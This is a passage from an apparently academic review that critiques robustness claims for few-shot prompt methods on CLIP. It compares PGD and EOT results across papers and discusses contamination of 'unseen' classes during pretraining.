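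Liu and colleagues also trained on one to sixteen labelled images per class from each of 11 datasets. With one image per class, CLBP had 41.13% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255, while the other prompt methods averaged about 2.43%. That average is close to the 2.29% they measured for undefended CLIP in their cross-dataset test, so training on one image per class gave the other methods almost no robustness. With 16 images per class, CLBP reached 65.08% and FAP, a method that learns prompts for both encoders, reached 34.61%.

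The paper credits the anchor for most of the lead with one image per class, but its ablations suggest that the number of views mattered far more. On DTD at ε = 4/255, CLBP's robust accuracy rose from 10.26% with one view to 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four, but did not rise further with more views. On DTD with 16 images per class, closing the loop raised robust accuracy only from 56.68% to 57.57%. Without the anchor, the loop and both small networks, the system still had 35.58% on DTD and 84.46% on Caltech101.

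### Whether the attack goes through the random views

Averaging over random views can defend against attacks, since cropping or shifting an image may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. But an attack may also fail because it is poorly designed. If the attacker computes gradients for one set of views and CLBP classifies the image using another, the perturbation may fail even though a better one exists.

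Liu and colleagues state that their attacker has access to every component and computes gradients through the whole procedure. This is possible in principle because the encoders, the small networks and the loop are all differentiable. Only the choice of which views to compare is not, and they hold it fixed when computing the gradient.

Their own adaptive test makes it doubtful that the main attack was that strong. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, handles a random defence by averaging the gradient over m random draws ω of the views at each PGD step:

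$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(x;\omega_i),\,y\big)$$

The table compares robust accuracy in this test with the main results, all at ε = 1/255. The main attack used 10 steps for the ImageNet-trained model and 100 for the models trained on 16 images per class. EOT used 100 steps for all models.

| Model and dataset | Main attack | EOT, m = 1 | EOT, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, DTD | 38.95% | 34.28% | 28.72% |
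| Trained on ImageNet, Caltech101 | 86.94% | 79.55% | 73.14% |
| 16 images per class, DTD | 57.57% | 22.93% | 19.28% |
| 16 images per class, Caltech101 | 92.01% | 68.64% | 60.37% |

With m = 1 there is no averaging, so EOT amounts to ordinary PGD with a fresh set of views at each step. An attack through the complete pipeline should have given about the same result. Instead, robust accuracy on DTD was 35 points lower in the 16-image test. The main attack may have used fixed views, or left the views out of its gradients, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

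Another comparison leads to the same conclusion. On DTD, Liu and colleagues report 47.34% robust accuracy for the 16-image model at ε = 4/255, more than twice the 19.28% that remained under EOT at 1/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so at 4/255 it can't be much above 19.28% and may be lower. Accuracy was also still falling between m = 1 and m = 4, the largest value they tried.

These tests change the ranking. FAP doesn't use random views, so its scores need no such correction. With 16 images per class, it scored 31.33% on DTD and 67.33% on Caltech101, and CLBP scored below both figures under EOT. The ImageNet-trained version of CLBP still scored higher than FAP, with 28.72% and 73.14% compared to 16.49% and 66.13%, although FAP faced only 10 attack steps in that test.

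The paper's AutoAttack results are inconclusive because they use only two gradient-based attacks from the set and omit Square Attack. The paper also reports no EOT results for the other datasets or for one image per class. The 52.77% is therefore probably too high, and the 41.13% should not count as established.

### Why scores at 1/255 and 8/255 do not compare

Most of the meta-learning results were measured at ε = 8/255. CLBP's score of 52.77% was measured at 1/255, where the perturbation limit is an eighth as large, so it doesn't show that CLBP is more robust than AQ or RESISTANCE.

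No conversion factor would fix this, because accuracy falls at different rates for different models and datasets. When Liu and colleagues raised the attack limit ε from 1/255 to 4/255 for the same FAP model, its robust accuracy fell by 59% on photographs of pets (from 30.19% to 12.27%) but by only 27% on DTD (from 14.29% to 10.47%).

The tasks also differ in number of classes and image size. ADAPT's 7.84% on the ImageNet variants is well above chance for hundreds of classes, whereas AQ's higher 18.81% on mini-ImageNet, after training on CIFAR-FS, is below chance for five. CLIP usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which give the attacker about seven times as many values to change as mini-ImageNet images do.

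The results for ADAPT and CLBP are not comparable, even at the same ε. Both papers tested FAP on new classes from the same 11 datasets, with 16 images per base class and 100-step PGD at 1/255, but Chen and colleagues measured 43.34% robust accuracy and Liu and colleagues 21.86%. The likely reason is the image encoder, because the ADAPT experiments start from TeCoA and the CLBP experiments from ordinary CLIP. The papers also used different numbers of attack steps in training. Even without the doubts about CLBP's attack, the 9-point difference between ADAPT-M (45.89%) and CLBP (54.92%) in these tests would not show which is better, because the results for FAP alone differ by 21 points.

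### What counts as unseen after pretraining

When a meta-learner is trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-FS, researchers can check which images it was trained on. They can't do this for CLIP, because OpenAI never published its training data. That data very probably includes images of cars, pets and food, and could include images from the test datasets themselves. A dataset that wasn't used to train the prompt may therefore still contain images, or kinds of images, that CLIP was trained on. The same concern applies to AMT's pretrained transformer.

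The problem is older than CLIP, according to *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026). The researchers pretrained ProtoNet and two similar learners in different ways to measure how much few-shot learners gain when their training and test classes come from the same dataset. They tested the learners on eight datasets of handwriting, historical symbols, music notation, medical images and photographs. Pretraining on other classes from the test dataset raised natural accuracy by 33.41 points over no pretraining, compared with 23.75 points for pretraining on a different dataset. Nearly ten points of the usual gain therefore depended on having plenty of images from the target domain.

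The difference was only 2 to 3 points on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, where neither kind of pretraining gained more than 14 points, but it was much larger for specialised material such as music notation. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the support images added 7.69 points after pretraining on another domain but only 1.37 after pretraining on the same one. Adaptation evidently has more to correct on an unfamiliar domain, at least on clean images. Their study shows why familiarity matters, but they tested neither CLIP nor any attack, so they didn't measure how much it helps a robust prompt.

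Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tested CLIP itself, again without attacks. They couldn't retrain it without the test classes, so they tried to remove what it had learned about those classes. They estimated how much each weight mattered for the target dataset and for other datasets, then shrank the weights that mattered mainly for the target. They applied 13 existing few-shot methods to the resulting model. The average accuracy of CoOp, the prompt method that ADAPT's code builds on, fell from 71.4% to 15.3% across seven datasets and several numbers of examples. Even with 16 images per class, it reached only 22%.

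Those figures may exaggerate how much CoOp depends on familiarity with the classes. A model that had never trained on the classes should do about as well as chance, but after the removal CLIP did far worse, classifying only 0.035% of images correctly from the class names. The procedure therefore seems to have pushed it away from the right answers. A new method from Kravets and colleagues brought accuracy back up to 77% with 16 images per class, so the altered model must still have contained useful features. As a check, they trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet with some classes left out, and they report a similar trend in few-shot accuracy.

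An encoder may have trained on many clean images of a class but no attacked ones, so tests of robust accuracy on new classes also need to consider whether it has trained on attacked images of them. TeCoA's adversarial fine-tuning normally covers all of ImageNet. If Chen and colleagues used the standard version, the encoder had already trained on attacked images of the "new" ImageNet classes in their split, and those classes were new only to the prompt.
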